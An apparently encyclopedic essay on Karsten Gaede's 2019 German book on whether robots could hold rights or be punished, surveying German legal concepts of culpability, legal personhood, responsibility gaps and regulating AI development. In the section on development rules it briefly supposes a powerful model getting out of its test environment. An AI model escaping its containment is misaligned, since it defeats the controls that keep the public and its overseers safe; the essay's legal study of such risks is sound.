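# Karsten Gaede's "Künstliche Intelligenz – Rechte und Strafen für Roboter?" (2019)

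## The book, its author and the legal concepts it relies on

Karsten Gaede's *Künstliche Intelligenz – Rechte und Strafen für Roboter?* (2019) is a short German book on how the law should treat artificial intelligence. The title, "Artificial Intelligence – Rights and Punishments for Robots?" in English, raises the questions of whether an AI system could have rights and whether a court could punish one. In the subtitle, *Plädoyer für eine Regulierung künstlicher Intelligenz jenseits ihrer reinen Anwendung*, Gaede, a professor of criminal law in Hamburg, calls for regulating AI "beyond its mere application", with rules that cover more than how people use it.

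Some of the German words are narrower than their English counterparts. *Strafen* are criminal punishments, such as imprisonment or a criminal fine, which a court imposes on someone it has found guilty. German lawyers do not count the regulatory fines that authorities impose, such as those for parking offences, as *Strafen*. *Plädoyer* can mean counsel's closing speech at a trial, so a German reader would expect the book to argue for a position. *Roboter* is a looser word. Gleß and Weigend, criminal law professors in Basel and Cologne, noted in a 2014 article that people often use it to mean intelligent or autonomous agents in general, which are systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on it. That usage covers share-trading programs as well as machines with arms.

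Nomos, a publisher in Baden-Baden, published the first edition in 2019, in print and online. It has 97 pages and is volume 18 of the series *Robotik und Recht* ("Robotics and Law"). Librarians created its catalogue record on 29 April 2019 and filed it under artificial intelligence, law and ethics. It was probably out by the start of June, because Gaede (2019) included it without comment in *Publikationsverzeichnis*, a list of his own publications dated 3 June, but marked several other titles as due at the end of the year. This account of the book is based on its catalogue record, Gaede's publication lists and later authors' descriptions of it, not on the full text.

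### The author and the series

Gaede has held a chair at Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg, since October 2014. According to his curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf* (Gaede, 2022), the chair covers German, European and international criminal law and procedure, with medical, business and tax crime as specialities, and he has also directed the school's institute for medical law since November 2017. The school's profile page, *Karsten Gaede*, also lists philosophy of law among his research interests.

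AI is not among those interests. The book was the only title on AI in his publication list of June 2019. Three years later, *Publikationsverzeichnis* (Gaede, 2022) still listed no second book on the subject and no articles on it, though he had added a 1,329-page handbook on doctors' criminal liability and several articles on the pandemic. He had written a short book before, an 89-page work on consent to medical treatment published in 2014, although his doctoral thesis on the right to a fair trial runs to 992 pages and his study of tax fraud to 900. Gaede wrote the AI book as a criminal lawyer with a general training in the foundations of his subject, not as part of a long research programme on machines, and his other work bears on it mainly through those foundations.

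Eric Hilgendorf of the University of Würzburg and Susanne Beck of the University of Hannover, both criminal lawyers, edit the series, in which specialists in the field publish. The Forschungsstelle RobotRecht, a research centre at Würzburg, is behind the series. Hilgendorf leads the centre, which usually has about ten doctoral researchers. Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020) recounted its history for its tenth anniversary in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*. The centre began with questions of product approval and liability, such as whether a high-tech wheelchair could get a licence. It then moved to automated driving, where it worked with Audi, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler, and later to AI. By 2020, Beck and colleagues thought that, alongside liability and data protection, the larger question of what stance society wants to take towards AI was becoming pressing, and that legal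 expertise alone could not answer it.

Nomos' series *Robotik und Recht* ran from 2012 to 2023 and reached 31 volumes. The publisher then added AI to the name and continued it as *Robotik, künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*. In the summary of one volume, Hilgendorf, Beck and colleagues describe the series as covering practically relevant legal questions about robotics, technization and digitization. A book on rights for robots is a little unusual in this mostly practical series, but it had predecessors there. Volume 9, *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (Gless and Seelmann, 2016), contained a chapter by Gerhard Seher on whether intelligent agents could be "persons" in criminal law, and another by Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona on the philosophical basis for treating a robot as a legal person.

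Other German criminal lawyers were asking the same questions in the months around publication. Hilgendorf lectured in Munich in June 2018 on the debate about the "electronic person" (slides, *Digitalisierung und Recht*, 2018). Janique Brüning of the University of Kiel was due to speak in the same city as Gaede's law school on 24 April 2019, five days before librarians created the record for his book. Universität Hamburg's announcement, *Unternehmen und Roboter als Täter?* (2019), gives her topic as companies and robots as offenders, and the criminal liability of "legal and electronic persons".

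### Weak and strong AI

German legal writers commonly divide AI into weak and strong. Weak AI is designed for limited tasks, such as planning a route, sorting job applications or marking suspicious patches on an X-ray. Strong AI is a hypothetical system whose mental abilities equal a human's.

The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come from the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and "weak AI" for the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Legal writers have moved towards using the terms as a scale of ability, and they tend to confuse what a system can do with whether it understands or experiences anything. A program might match people at every intellectual task and have no inner life, or have some faint experience and be bad at most things. It is not obvious whether either program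 would count as strong or weak AI, or how to classify a system that handles a very wide range of work when nobody can say whether it has a mind.

The division is nevertheless useful to lawyers. When a system built for a limited task injures someone, they look for the responsible person, whether manufacturer, programmer, owner or user. It becomes natural to ask about the system itself only when they are considering something like a human mind.

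### Legal subjects

A legal subject (*Rechtssubjekt*) is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. A legal object is something a subject can own, sell or damage. For example, a car is a legal object, while its owner and the limited company that built it are legal subjects.

German law recognizes two main kinds of legal subject. Human beings have this status from birth under section 1 of the Civil Code, whatever their abilities. Companies have it by statute, because it is convenient for business if the firm itself, rather than each shareholder, owns the factory and owes the debts. A legal subject therefore doesn't need a mind or a body. It also doesn't need to have every legal right, since a company can own land but cannot marry or vote.

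The law can protect a being without giving it rights. The Civil Code states that animals are not things, and a separate statute forbids people to cause them pain without good reason, but neither gives a dog any rights. The duties fall on humans, and the state enforces them. For most purposes, the rules on things still apply to animals.

The electronic person, or e-person, would be a new legal status that gave an AI system its own rights and duties. The European Parliament publicized the idea widely in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider such a status, in the long run, for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause. The proposal concerned compensation rather than imprisonment, and it did not rest on any claim that robots have minds.

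### The law as it is and as it might be

In Germany today, no statute makes an AI system a legal subject, and no criminal court could convict one. This is the position *de lege lata*, under the law as it stands. It leaves open the question *de lege ferenda*, what legislators ought to do. German monographs often discuss both. For example, Victoria Ibold's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* (2024) examines manufacturers' criminal liability for AI products first under current law and then with a view to reform.

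The distinction matters more than usual here because "Can a robot have rights?" can be about either current law or what parliament could enact. A lawyer who answers no based on the Civil Code doesn't necessarily disagree with one who answers yes because parliament could create such rights.

Parliament has more freedom to give robots the rights in Gaede's title than to subject them to the punishments. It can create new legal subjects by ordinary statute, as it did with the limited company. But the Federal Constitutional Court derives the rule that there is no punishment without culpability from human dignity and the rule of law. In its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, the Court counted this rule among the parts of the constitution that not even an amendment can remove. A reformer who wants to punish machines therefore has to show that a machine can be culpable, or that the proposed sanction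 is not a punishment.

### Culpability

Culpability (*Schuld*) is the personal blameworthiness of the offender. German criminal courts consider it last, after asking whether the act fits the definition of an offence and whether it was unlawful. Killing an attacker in self-defence fits the definition of homicide but is lawful, so the court does not go on to consider culpability. A person who kills in a psychotic state acts unlawfully, but is not culpable and cannot be punished if the illness made them unable to see that the act was wrong or to act on that insight. The Criminal Code also makes culpability the basis for fixing the sentence.

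The classic definition of culpability comes from a decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, of 18 March 1952 (BGHSt 2, 194, at page 200). A defence lawyer had pressed a client for a fee by threatening to drop her case, and the court had to decide what should happen if the lawyer had believed this was allowed. To do so, the judges had to define blame. They held that a court blames offenders for deciding to do wrong when they could have behaved lawfully and decided to do right. A person who could not have known that an act was forbidden is therefore not culpable, because that person never saw a choice between right and wrong.

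Gaede knows this area of law well. Section 17 of the Criminal Code later codified the rule on unavoidable mistakes of law. He has written a commentary on that section and a 2013 article on citizens who break the law on a lawyer's advice.

The 1952 judges based their formula on the view that human beings have a disposition to free, responsible, moral self-determination. They held that people can therefore choose right over wrong once they are morally mature, unless illness has paralysed or destroyed this capacity. Critics have long objected that no court can prove that a defendant could have chosen otherwise at the moment of the act. Many German scholars now require less, for instance only that the offender was able to respond to legal norms. Whether a machine could ever qualify depends partly on how much is required.

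Some writers have doubted that culpability deserves its central place. An older essay, Humanistische Union's *Die Schuld im Strafrecht*, points to a reform movement that preferred measures of improvement and security to retribution. It also points to the language of "social defence" at the United Nations, and remarks that defence does not presuppose a culpable attack. German courts can impose both punishments and preventive measures, such as committing a dangerous offender to a psychiatric hospital, and some of the preventive measures do not require culpability.

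### Rights without punishment

Holding rights and being open to punishment are separate matters. A five-year-old can inherit a house and, through a guardian, sue anyone who damages it. If the same child burns down the neighbour's barn, no criminal court can try the child, because the Criminal Code treats everyone under fourteen as incapable of culpability. The child does not owe compensation either, because children under seven are not liable for damage they cause.

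A limited company owns property, makes contracts and, unlike the child, has to pay for the damage it causes. Yet German law does not impose criminal punishment (*Strafe*) on companies. If a manager pays a bribe on the firm's behalf, the court can send the manager to prison, while the firm faces a regulatory fine, which may run into the millions. The traditional reason is that a company makes no choices of its own for which anyone could blame it. German law could treat companies differently, as Switzerland and the United States do by convicting them.

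Both examples involve having rights without being subject to punishment. For an example of the reverse, one has to go back to Roman law, under which slaves were property but could be criminally punished. Scholars in this field take the comparison seriously. Gless and Seelmann's volume on intelligent agents includes a separate historical part on the liability of slave owners.

The company is the example criminal lawyers have discussed most. In their 2019 essay *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, Gless and Wohlers note that the debate about the e-person raises, from a different angle, a problem that the debate about punishing companies should already have cleared up. The problem is whether punishment presupposes personhood and, if it does, what someone or something must be like before a court can hold it culpable. Wohlers had previously employed Gaede as a research assistant in Zurich.

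## Whether AI systems could hold rights or be punished

Gaede's subtitle does not show how he answers the two questions in his title, since someone could call for wider regulation of AI and still reject both rights and punishments for machines.

Current law neither gives AI systems rights nor provides for punishing them, so the German debate of 2019 was about what parliament should do, and about strong AI. Gaede could have refused machines any legal status on principle, accepted a limited status for existing systems because it is useful to people, or reserved rights for a strong AI with interests of its own. He could have ruled out punishment permanently because only humans can be culpable, or only for now because no machine yet meets the conditions for it.

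### Legal status as a tool for other people

In its resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament treated legal status for robots as a matter of convenience, as the law does for companies. It asked the Commission to examine six options. The first five concerned insurance and compensation funds, including a register linking each robot to its fund, and the last was to give robots legal status as electronic persons ("e-persons").

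Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist. Today the cyclist has to find a person or company that is liable, and may have to prove which of several firms made the mistake. If the robot were an e-person, the cyclist could sue the robot, and its fund would pay. In *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, Gleß and Weigend (2014) mention a similar proposal in civil law, under which intelligent agents would be liable in their own right through a fund set up beforehand.

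But a robot earns nothing for itself, so the money has to come from manufacturers, owners or users. If they pay for insurance, the cyclist is just as well off when the insurer pays directly, as happens after car accidents. If the robot's fund is too small, the manufacturer can use it to avoid liability, as a parent company can use an empty subsidiary. Wendehorst (2020), a professor of civil law in Vienna, rejected the e-person and attributed any gaps in liability to other causes, such as networked devices, which make it hard to find out what caused the damage. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself stated that it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

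Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, had made a more modest proposal in a 2018 article. He wanted to give software agents partial legal capacity, meaning only the legal powers they need for their job. A program that buys spare parts for a factory, for example, chooses the supplier, negotiates the price and concludes the contract, perhaps on terms that nobody at the factory has seen. A contract needs a declaration of intent from someone, so lawyers usually attribute the program's declaration to the factory owner, who knew nothing about it. Teubner would treat the program as the owner's representative, like an employee in the purchasing department. The contract would still bind the owner, who would also be liable for the program's mistakes as for an employee's. A representative doesn't need full legal capacity. Under the Civil Code, a sixteen-year-old can conclude a contract for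 someone else that they could not conclude alone for themselves.

Spilgies (2026) points out in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a dissertation on AI and criminal law, that Teubner offers this status only to programs that meet legal criteria of autonomy, which he sums up as decision-making under uncertainty. One criterion is intentionality in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has it if people can best predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and aims. A chess program meets this criterion, whether or not it has a mind, because its opponent can best predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win.

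Teubner's proposal makes the most difference when a program errs although its owner was careful. Someone who uses a tool carefully is not at fault, but an employer is liable for an employee's mistake in carrying out a contract. Parliament could get the same result with a rule on liability for software, without making the program even a partial legal subject, so the case for Teubner's solution is that it fits existing contract law, not that the program is owed anything. He proposed only partial legal personality because software agents act for people and companies, not in their own interest.

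### Rights for the machine's own sake

A different argument for legal status rests on the machine's own interests. A fund that pays an injured cyclist does not benefit the robot. For a robot to have rights for its own sake, things must be able to go well or badly for it. Gleß and Weigend quote John Locke, who in 1690 applied the word "person" only to "intelligent agents" capable of law, happiness and misery.

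Spilgies reports that Erhardt and Mona, in their chapter in the volume edited by Gless and Seelmann, hold that being a person depends on properties the candidate really has, so society cannot make something a person simply by deciding to treat it as one. They also hold a compatibilist view of free will, which means that someone can act freely even if earlier causes determine what they do. Together these views would allow a strong AI to be a person. Being programmed by engineers would not rule out freedom for the AI, just as genes and upbringing do not rule it out for humans. But the machine would need to have the relevant abilities, not just imitate them well.

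Telling the two apart is hard. Gleß and Weigend describe the Eliza effect, in which people unconsciously read human motives into what a machine does. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum's program that simulated a psychotherapist. Carers have found that patients with dementia can bond emotionally with an animal-shaped robot because they attribute feelings to it. A patient's affection is therefore poor evidence that the robot has interests, and a test based on how people react to a machine would give manufacturers an incentive to make it likeable.

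Many German lawyers would object that only human beings have dignity. Article 1 of the Basic Law protects "human dignity", which German constitutional lawyers treat as the foundation of the other basic rights. In an open letter to the European Commission in April 2018, more than 150 experts argued that a legal status modelled on the natural person would give robots human rights, including a right to dignity, and so conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

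The Federal Constitutional Court addressed a related question in 1992, in a case about the horror film *The Evil Dead*. At the time, the Criminal Code banned depictions of cruel violence against "humans", and the lower courts had applied the ban to scenes with zombies. The Constitutional Court held that the word did not cover human-like creatures. Parliament later added such creatures to the provision to restrict what people may show, not to protect the creatures themselves. In the same decision, the Court explained that every human being has dignity regardless of abilities, achievements or social status, including people who cannot act meaningfully because of their condition.

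This explanation protects infants and people with severe dementia, whom a test of intelligence or self-awareness could exclude. It also means that a clever machine does not acquire dignity by passing such a test. But if being human is enough for dignity, it doesn't follow that nothing else could be. Even if only humans have dignity, parliament could still grant a machine lesser rights by ordinary statute, such as a right not to suffer needlessly, which a guardian could enforce. The objection is therefore strong against equal status for machines but rather weak against such limited protection.

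### Whether a machine acts and could have acted otherwise

Courts have not always reserved punishment for humans. Gleß and Weigend recount the 1474 trial in Basel of a cock accused of laying an egg from which a basilisk, a mythical reptile, would hatch. The court had the bird put to death. Some historians explain such trials as protection against the devil's work, others as retribution. The legal historian Eva Schumann doubts that animals stood trial in the German lands at all.

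A modern court would first have to find that the machine acted. Under the older causal theory, an act is any willed movement of the body. This excludes uncontrollable reflexes and cases where one person uses another as an object, for example by throwing them at a third person. Gleß and Weigend think a learning robot meets this definition because no human controls it at every moment. A vacuum cleaner does not meet it, and a search engine is a hard case because it has no body to move.

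The later "final" theory of action requires the act to express the agent's own purpose. The agent must at least know what it is doing and that this can affect other people's lives, and in 2014 nobody assumed that machines knew either. Gleß and Weigend conclude that whether a machine can act depends largely on how "act" is defined, because a definition that requires more self-aware purpose excludes more machines.

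Gerhard Seher of the Freie Universität Berlin, writing in Gless and Seelmann's volume, counts behaviour as an act only if norms can steer it. He reasons that legal norms are commands, and that it makes sense to address a command only to someone who can understand and follow it. He cites the ruler in *The Little Prince* who wonders who would be in the wrong if he ordered a general to fly from flower to flower like a butterfly and the general failed to obey. Under Seher's definition, a court has to address part of the dispute about culpability at the start of its examination, when it decides whether there was an act. A robot that avoids hospitals because its map marks them as forbidden does what the rule requires, but it is doubtful whether it has understood a command.

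To punish a machine, a court would have to find that it could have acted otherwise. The Federal Court of Justice's 1952 formula, which bases culpability on a disposition to free moral self-determination, seems to exclude machines outright. But Gleß and Weigend point out that brain researchers have disputed that humans have free will in this sense, and that criminal lawyers had largely come, long before that, to treat culpability as something people ascribe to one another in the light of social expectations, which a court does not establish by examining the defendant's brain.

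A machine's unpredictability does not show that it can be blamed for its decisions. Some of the shopping programs that Gleß and Weigend describe contain a random generator, so even the developer cannot predict what they will recommend next. Nobody would conclude that such a program could have decided better and is to blame because it did not.

The functional account of culpability does not require proof of free will. On this view, mainly associated with the criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs, courts ascribe culpability to whoever they identify as the responsible author of the conflict behind the offence. People treat each other as free because society is organized that way. Simmler and Markwalder (2017), in *Roboter in der Verantwortung?*, linked the responsibility of robots to this older debate. If culpability depends on ascription, a machine's inner workings are no longer a decisive obstacle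 to holding it culpable. But a functionalist still has to explain why anyone would ascribe culpability to a machine, and what would make the ascription more than a figure of speech.

### Whether it can understand blame

Gleß and Weigend argue that a court can ascribe culpability only to someone who can judge their own past decisions by ethical standards, or in everyday language, have a good or bad conscience. An agent without this ability cannot answer when others blame it. Society can protect itself against such an agent, as it does against a wild animal or a person with severe delusions, but cannot punish it.

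Gleß and Weigend test the condition on a delivery drone that has to deliver a parcel by five in the afternoon without disturbing people on the way. Its programmers give it plus points for following the rules and penalty points for breaking them, for instance by flying low over a hospital. It adds up the points after each trip and learns to choose better routes. Even if the drone still flew over several hospitals, they think blaming it would make sense only if its points system served the same function as a human's ethical self-assessment. The law would then have to relax its idea of insight into wrongdoing, so that the drone need only recognize a behaviour as unwanted and rate it negatively for that reason.

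This seems too generous, since a thermostat also registers a deviation and corrects it. A person who understands blame can dispute it, for example by saying that the rule is unjust or that the patient on board was dying, and can accept that the critics were right. A drone that only counts points can do none of this, however many rules its programmers include. A strong AI might be able to, and Gleß and Weigend expressly limit their negative answer to the machines of their time.

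Jakobs' version of functionalism adds that others must regard the offender as an equal. Spilgies quotes his condition that a culpable person is someone "defined as an equal" and competent to dispute the validity of the norm. On this view, a burglar's act amounts to a claim that the ban on burglary doesn't apply, and punishing the burglar publicly rejects that claim. Nobody sees such a claim in hail smashing a greenhouse, or in a robot's malfunction as long as people see the robot as a thing. Spilgies adds that, as society now stands, only a human being can be culpable.

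Jakobs' condition explains why punishing today's machines would be pointless, but it does not exclude machines permanently, because society's view of who counts as an equal changes. Many modern lawyers justify punishment in a way that requires equality, but not every legal system has required it. Roman courts, for example, punished slaves. If a strong AI argued in court against the rule it had broken, it would also be harder to maintain that a machine cannot dispute a norm.

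### What punishment would achieve

Gleß and Weigend argue that even a machine that met all these conditions would be difficult to punish. The operator or a liability fund would end up paying any fine, because the machine has no property, or at any rate no idea that it has any. Destroying or completely reprogramming the machine outwardly resembles the death penalty, but it would not affect the machine as it would a human, because the machine has no will to survive. Countries that punish companies face a similar problem, although there the sanction is ultimately meant for the shareholders and other people behind the firm. If the real target of a robot's fine is its owner, a court can examine the owner's conduct directly.

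Supporters of punishing machines sometimes argue that people will lose trust in the law if a robot does harm and goes unpunished. Spilgies objects that the same argument could justify punishing small children. Harm weakens a norm only if people already see whoever caused it as capable of defying the norm, and whether they see robots that way is the question in dispute.

According to Gleß and Weigend, punishing machines would require engineers to build ones that associate certain changes to themselves with moral disapproval. Such a machine might well be able to suffer, and then it would have interests that deserve protection. It is hard to see how a legislator could create a being that minds punishment and refuse it all rights. The law can consistently grant rights to those it does not punish, as it does with children, but punishing a being that has no rights is much harder to defend.

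### An illustration: a care robot gives a fatal dose

In an invented case, a nursing home uses a self-learning robot that hands out painkillers at night and adjusts the doses to how residents react. Over several months, it learns that restless residents sleep after a larger dose. One night it gives an 84-year-old woman a fatal dose. Keßel's *Robin* stages a similar case, in which a care android is on trial in 2040 over a fatal overdose.

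If someone programmed the robot to kill, that person is guilty of intentional homicide and the robot is the weapon. Otherwise prosecutors have to consider negligence, which requires that the death was foreseeable and that someone failed to take proper care. The manufacturer may argue that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn. Gleß and Weigend reject this defence because anyone who releases a learning machine has to expect it to behave unpredictably. They compare the manufacturer to a zoo director who lets a tiger out and then argues that wild animals are unpredictable.

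So the case depends on whether the people involved took enough care. Manufacturers must test a product to the current state of science and technology, watch how it performs after sale, warn users and if necessary recall it. In Gless and Seelmann's volume, Michael Decker describes a more specific precaution for learning robots, which is to let the robot learn in the background but have staff check what it has learned, for example at a regular service, before it may act on it. A maintenance technician cannot make this check alone, because only someone who knows the field, here a doctor or pharmacist, can judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable. The check must also confirm that the robot has not unlearned something important. If the manufacturer let the robot give new doses unchecked, a charge of negligent homicide is plausible. The home's manager could face the same charge for ignoring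 earlier overdoses, as could a nurse who switched off an alarm.

If everyone met the required standards and the woman still died, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that an AI system has caused harm and no human can be held criminally responsible. Gleß and Weigend accept that such cases will occur. They argue that if society wants the benefits of learning machines, it would be unfair to use criminal law to shift the whole remaining risk onto the operator, and they suggest insurance or strict civil liability for the damage. How much risk is acceptable depends on how useful the machine is, and little is acceptable where lives are at stake. Society already accepts this arrangement in medicine, where a patient may die from a rare side effect of a properly tested drug without anyone going to prison.

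This problem predates AI. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, places responsibility for innovation between strict liability, negligence and permitted risk, and goes back to a 1993 debate about criminal law in the "risk society", when the worry was nuclear power and genetic engineering. Spilgies lists several criminal lawyers who doubt that AI opens a significant gap. Judging by the care robot example, a gap remains mainly where legislators and courts have decided to tolerate a risk, and they can narrow it by demanding more care from humans.

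Punishing the robot would not close it. Reprogramming would stop the robot from giving such doses, and the manufacturer could send the correction to every other robot of the same type, whereas imprisoning one burglar does not correct all the others. A conviction would add only blame, which the robot would not understand. The family might find some satisfaction in it, but they might also feel that the court had punished a machine instead of the people who chose to use it. Gleß and Weigend mention that holding the machine even imperfectly responsible could relieve the humans behind it of responsibility. In the nursing home, this would be a reason not to hold the robot responsible, since the manager and the manufacturer are the ones who can prevent another death.

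Under current law the robot is the home's property, so the home may switch it off whenever it likes, provided it preserves the evidence. The Civil Code also allows a visitor to damage the robot to avert a danger it poses, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. Making the robot an e-person for liability purposes would change little, since a company is also a legal person and its shareholders can dissolve it.

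If the robot were a strong AI with interests of its own, people would still be allowed to stop it during an attack, just as they may stop a human attacker who is mentally ill and not culpable. They would need a further reason to keep it switched off once the danger had passed, and a much stronger reason to delete its memory. Switching it off would be closer to anaesthetising it than to killing it, provided that everything it had learned was preserved and someone intended to switch it on again.

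## Regulating AI beyond its application

In the nursing home case, the law applies once a robot is already handing out medicine. The word "mere" in Gaede's subtitle suggests that he accepts rules on such uses but thinks they are not enough. The subtitle does not specify what else he wants parliament to regulate, or whether he would use bans, permits, duties or criminal offences.

Gaede may mean that the law should cover development, so that companies have duties while they are still training a system. He may mean that it should settle the status of the machines themselves, because a statute giving a robot rights is not a rule about how people use it. Or he may want parliament to decide whether anyone should build a strong AI. These readings are compatible. The main title is evidence against a reading confined to laboratory safety, which would not require discussing robots' rights.

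Whether to regulate AI beyond its application may depend on whether machines can have rights or be punished. If a strong AI could have rights, parliament would have a reason to act before someone builds one, since the owner might not be free to switch it off afterwards. If machines could never have rights, the case for regulating more than their use would have to rest on the danger to people. Anyone who thinks that courts cannot punish machines has a reason to support criminal offences for the people who make them.

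### Using, developing and creating

If a company trains a powerful model on its own servers and never releases it, a rule on how customers may use AI doesn't apply. The model could still do harm, for instance if a thief copies it or it gets out of its test environment. A rule on development could require the company to secure the servers, test the model at fixed stages or get a permit before training.

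Suppose the laboratory is perfectly secure and the model can suffer. Rules meant to protect the public would keep everyone outside safe, but the model would still be a victim. Only a rule on creation would address whether the company may make such a being.

German law already has rules of each kind outside AI. Traffic law governs how people use cars. The Genetic Engineering Act requires a permit for the riskier kinds of laboratory work, even if no organism is meant to leave the laboratory. The Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding vertebrates if the breeder has to expect that the offspring will suffer from inherited defects, so it protects animals that do not exist yet by preventing their existence.

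### Reißmann's offence of duplicating a human mind

In the same year as Gaede's book, Reißmann (2019), a research assistant at the University of Passau, drafted a criminal offence aimed at the creation of virtual human consciousness. His article, *Strafrechtlicher Schutz des virtuellen menschlichen Bewusstseins?*, starts from an American start-up that offered to preserve customers' brains with a chemical solution, in the hope that later technology would copy the preserved minds and upload them to a virtual world. The procedure kills the customer. Reißmann calls his article purely philosophical and assumes that the upload works. In his scenario, the uploaded person feels a body, breathes, eats, feels pain and has memories and free will, but does not age or fall ill.

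Reißmann first imagines someone switching off the server. A German court could not convict that person of manslaughter, because the offence protects only human beings who have been born. He considers stretching the word "human" to cover the copy but decides against it because the copy consists of data streams, not bodily life. He then argues that parliament would have to amend the Basic Law to give the copy dignity and a right to virtual existence, because the form in which an individual exists does not affect whether it deserves protection.

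The two steps fit together badly. If existing as data does not matter for protection, it is hard to see why it should decide who counts as human. The best defence of his position is probably that courts may not extend a criminal offence by analogy, so a change this large belongs with parliament.

For the act of creation, Reißmann turns to section 6 of the Embryo Protection Act. Under that section, artificially producing a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person carries up to five years in prison. His draft would set the same maximum for virtually duplicating an image of a human consciousness if that consciousness can live on as a human does. Attempts would also be punishable. The offence would cover running the copy in a robot's body but not merely storing a few of someone's memories.

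His reason for the ban is the dignity of the person copied. Most constitutional lawyers see cloning as a violation of the genetic donor's dignity, and Reißmann thinks a digital copy could be worse. A clone grows up in different circumstances and becomes a different person, but an uploaded copy starts out sharing most of its life story with the original. If the copy later entered the physical world in a machine, two almost identical individuals would live side by side.

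So the draft punishes the creation of AI, but mainly to protect someone who already exists. Creating a newly designed AI that copied nobody would presumably remain legal. Reißmann also leaves out AI that can reason in highly complex ways but feels and senses differently from humans. The offence would therefore not cover a machine that suffered in an unfamiliar way, although its suffering is the most obvious reason to regulate creation separately from development.

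Reißmann accepts that people would break the ban, so he also asks how the law should protect the copies they make. Parliament would therefore have to decide what rights the copies have even if it banned making them. He wants deleting a copy to carry the same sentencing range as killing a human, rather than be treated as damage to a server. Causing a copy pain by reprogramming its world would count as bodily harm. Police who raid an illegal laboratory could not, then, just switch off the servers. The state would have to keep them running, perhaps indefinitely, and decide who represents the individuals on them.

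Reißmann favors protecting the copies even if it is doubtful that they feel anything, because people might otherwise cause them considerable suffering. This is persuasive for a copied human mind, since the original certainly had feelings, but weaker for a machine designed from scratch, which has no original to compare it with. The burden of the precaution also matters. Treating an existing system gently may require little, whereas forbidding anyone to build it means giving up whatever good it would have done.

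### Objections to acting early

One objection is that the harm is speculative. In their introduction to a 2020 conference, Raue and von Ungern-Sternberg set strong AI aside as science fiction and discussed only the weak AI that already existed. That was reasonable for a conference, and a parliament with limited time might make the same choice. Any rules it wrote now might also not fit the technology that eventually arrives.

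The history of cloning supports both sides. As Reißmann notes, the criminal lawyer Sternberg-Lieben still counted cloning among the problems closer to science fiction in 1988. Germany's parliament banned it two years later, before the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. But scientists made Dolly by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg. German lawyers then disagreed about whether the ban covered this method, because it involves no fertilised egg and the clone does not share quite all of the donor's genes. Parliament had acted in time but had not described the right technique. However, it had decided before any clinic or investor had money at stake.

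Frauke Rostalski, a criminal lawyer in Cologne and at the time a new member of the German Ethics Council, argued for early rules in a podcast interview, which Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published as *Wir müssen auf Weitsicht fahren und fragen*. She said that new developments in biomedicine had too often arrived before any rules existed, and that the reaction was then often total overregulation. Acting early gives legislators time to think, but it doesn't guarantee moderation. The cloning ban is a partial counterexample to her argument, since parliament acted early and still chose a complete ban backed by prison.

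In 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a speculative danger in a case about the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that parliament itself must make the fundamental decision on such a technology and must reconsider it if circumstances change. It also held that the constitution does not require the state to exclude every conceivable risk, and that citizens have to bear the risks that remain beyond the limits of practical reason. By that standard, parliament may regulate strong AI early, but nobody could easily force it to.

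Georg Ress, a former judge at the European Court of Human Rights, asks in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für das Europarecht und Völkerrecht* (2023) whether constitutions oblige states to regulate the development of AI, and if necessary contain it, to keep their citizens safe. He also asks whether states should use criminal law, and leaves both questions open. He proposes a basic right to a controllable and limitable application of AI, which he prefers to rights for machines. As worded, this right concerns the application of AI, while Gaede wants regulation to go beyond application. Elsewhere Ress goes further and argues that making dangerous products already calls for statutes and state supervision, including of the supply chain for chips.

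### Nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious

A second objection is harder to answer. Rostalski doubts that anything running on algorithms will ever be conscious. When her interviewer, Karsten Wendland, asked how long it would take, she answered "long, if ever". She still wants society to prepare. In her view, people infer that others have an inner life because those others resemble them and because evidence builds up over time. If the evidence that a machine had an inner life ever became strong enough, the law would have to respond, for example by granting it rights.

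Wendland described how evidence that a machine feels pain can mislead. Engineers build robot lawnmowers that remember hitting a tree and steer around it next time, and computer scientists call this function a sense of pain. The term becomes misleading when marketing departments pick it up. If an offence covered anyone who builds a machine that can feel pain, a prosecutor would have to prove that the machine has this ability, which experts cannot agree on, and the Basic Law requires criminal statutes to be definite enough for people to know what they forbid. Reißmann's draft partly avoids the problem because it is tied to copying a human, though a court would still have to decide whether the copy lives on as a human does.

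Another difficulty is that a developer might create consciousness by accident. Wendland mentioned the view that it might appear because somebody had soldered on one wire too many. Such a developer would lack the intent that criminal offences normally require. A permit system would work better here, because an authority can ask in advance what a laboratory is building, which signs of consciousness it will look for and when it will stop. The authority can also adjust the conditions as the science changes, whereas amending a criminal statute is slow and awkward.

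### Freedom of research

The Basic Law guarantees freedom of research without a clause allowing parliament to restrict it by ordinary statute, so any restriction has to serve another interest that the constitution protects. This favours Reißmann's offence, which rests on the dignity of an existing human being. A ban meant to spare machines from suffering would have a much weaker constitutional basis. Animal protection had the same problem until 2002, when parliament wrote it into the Basic Law and so gave it constitutional weight against freedom of research. Rules on dangerous development would be easier to justify, because the constitution protects life and health.

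Wendland asked Rostalski about an unnamed colleague's advice that researchers should not work on conscious machines for thirty years because they might build computers capable of suffering. Rostalski was not persuaded. She said the same reasoning appears in bioethics, in the argument that people with certain illnesses should not be born, and that nobody can judge what quality of life means to someone else. She added that a being that can suffer may also have a good life if people treat it responsibly. She considered the danger to humans a better reason for caution.

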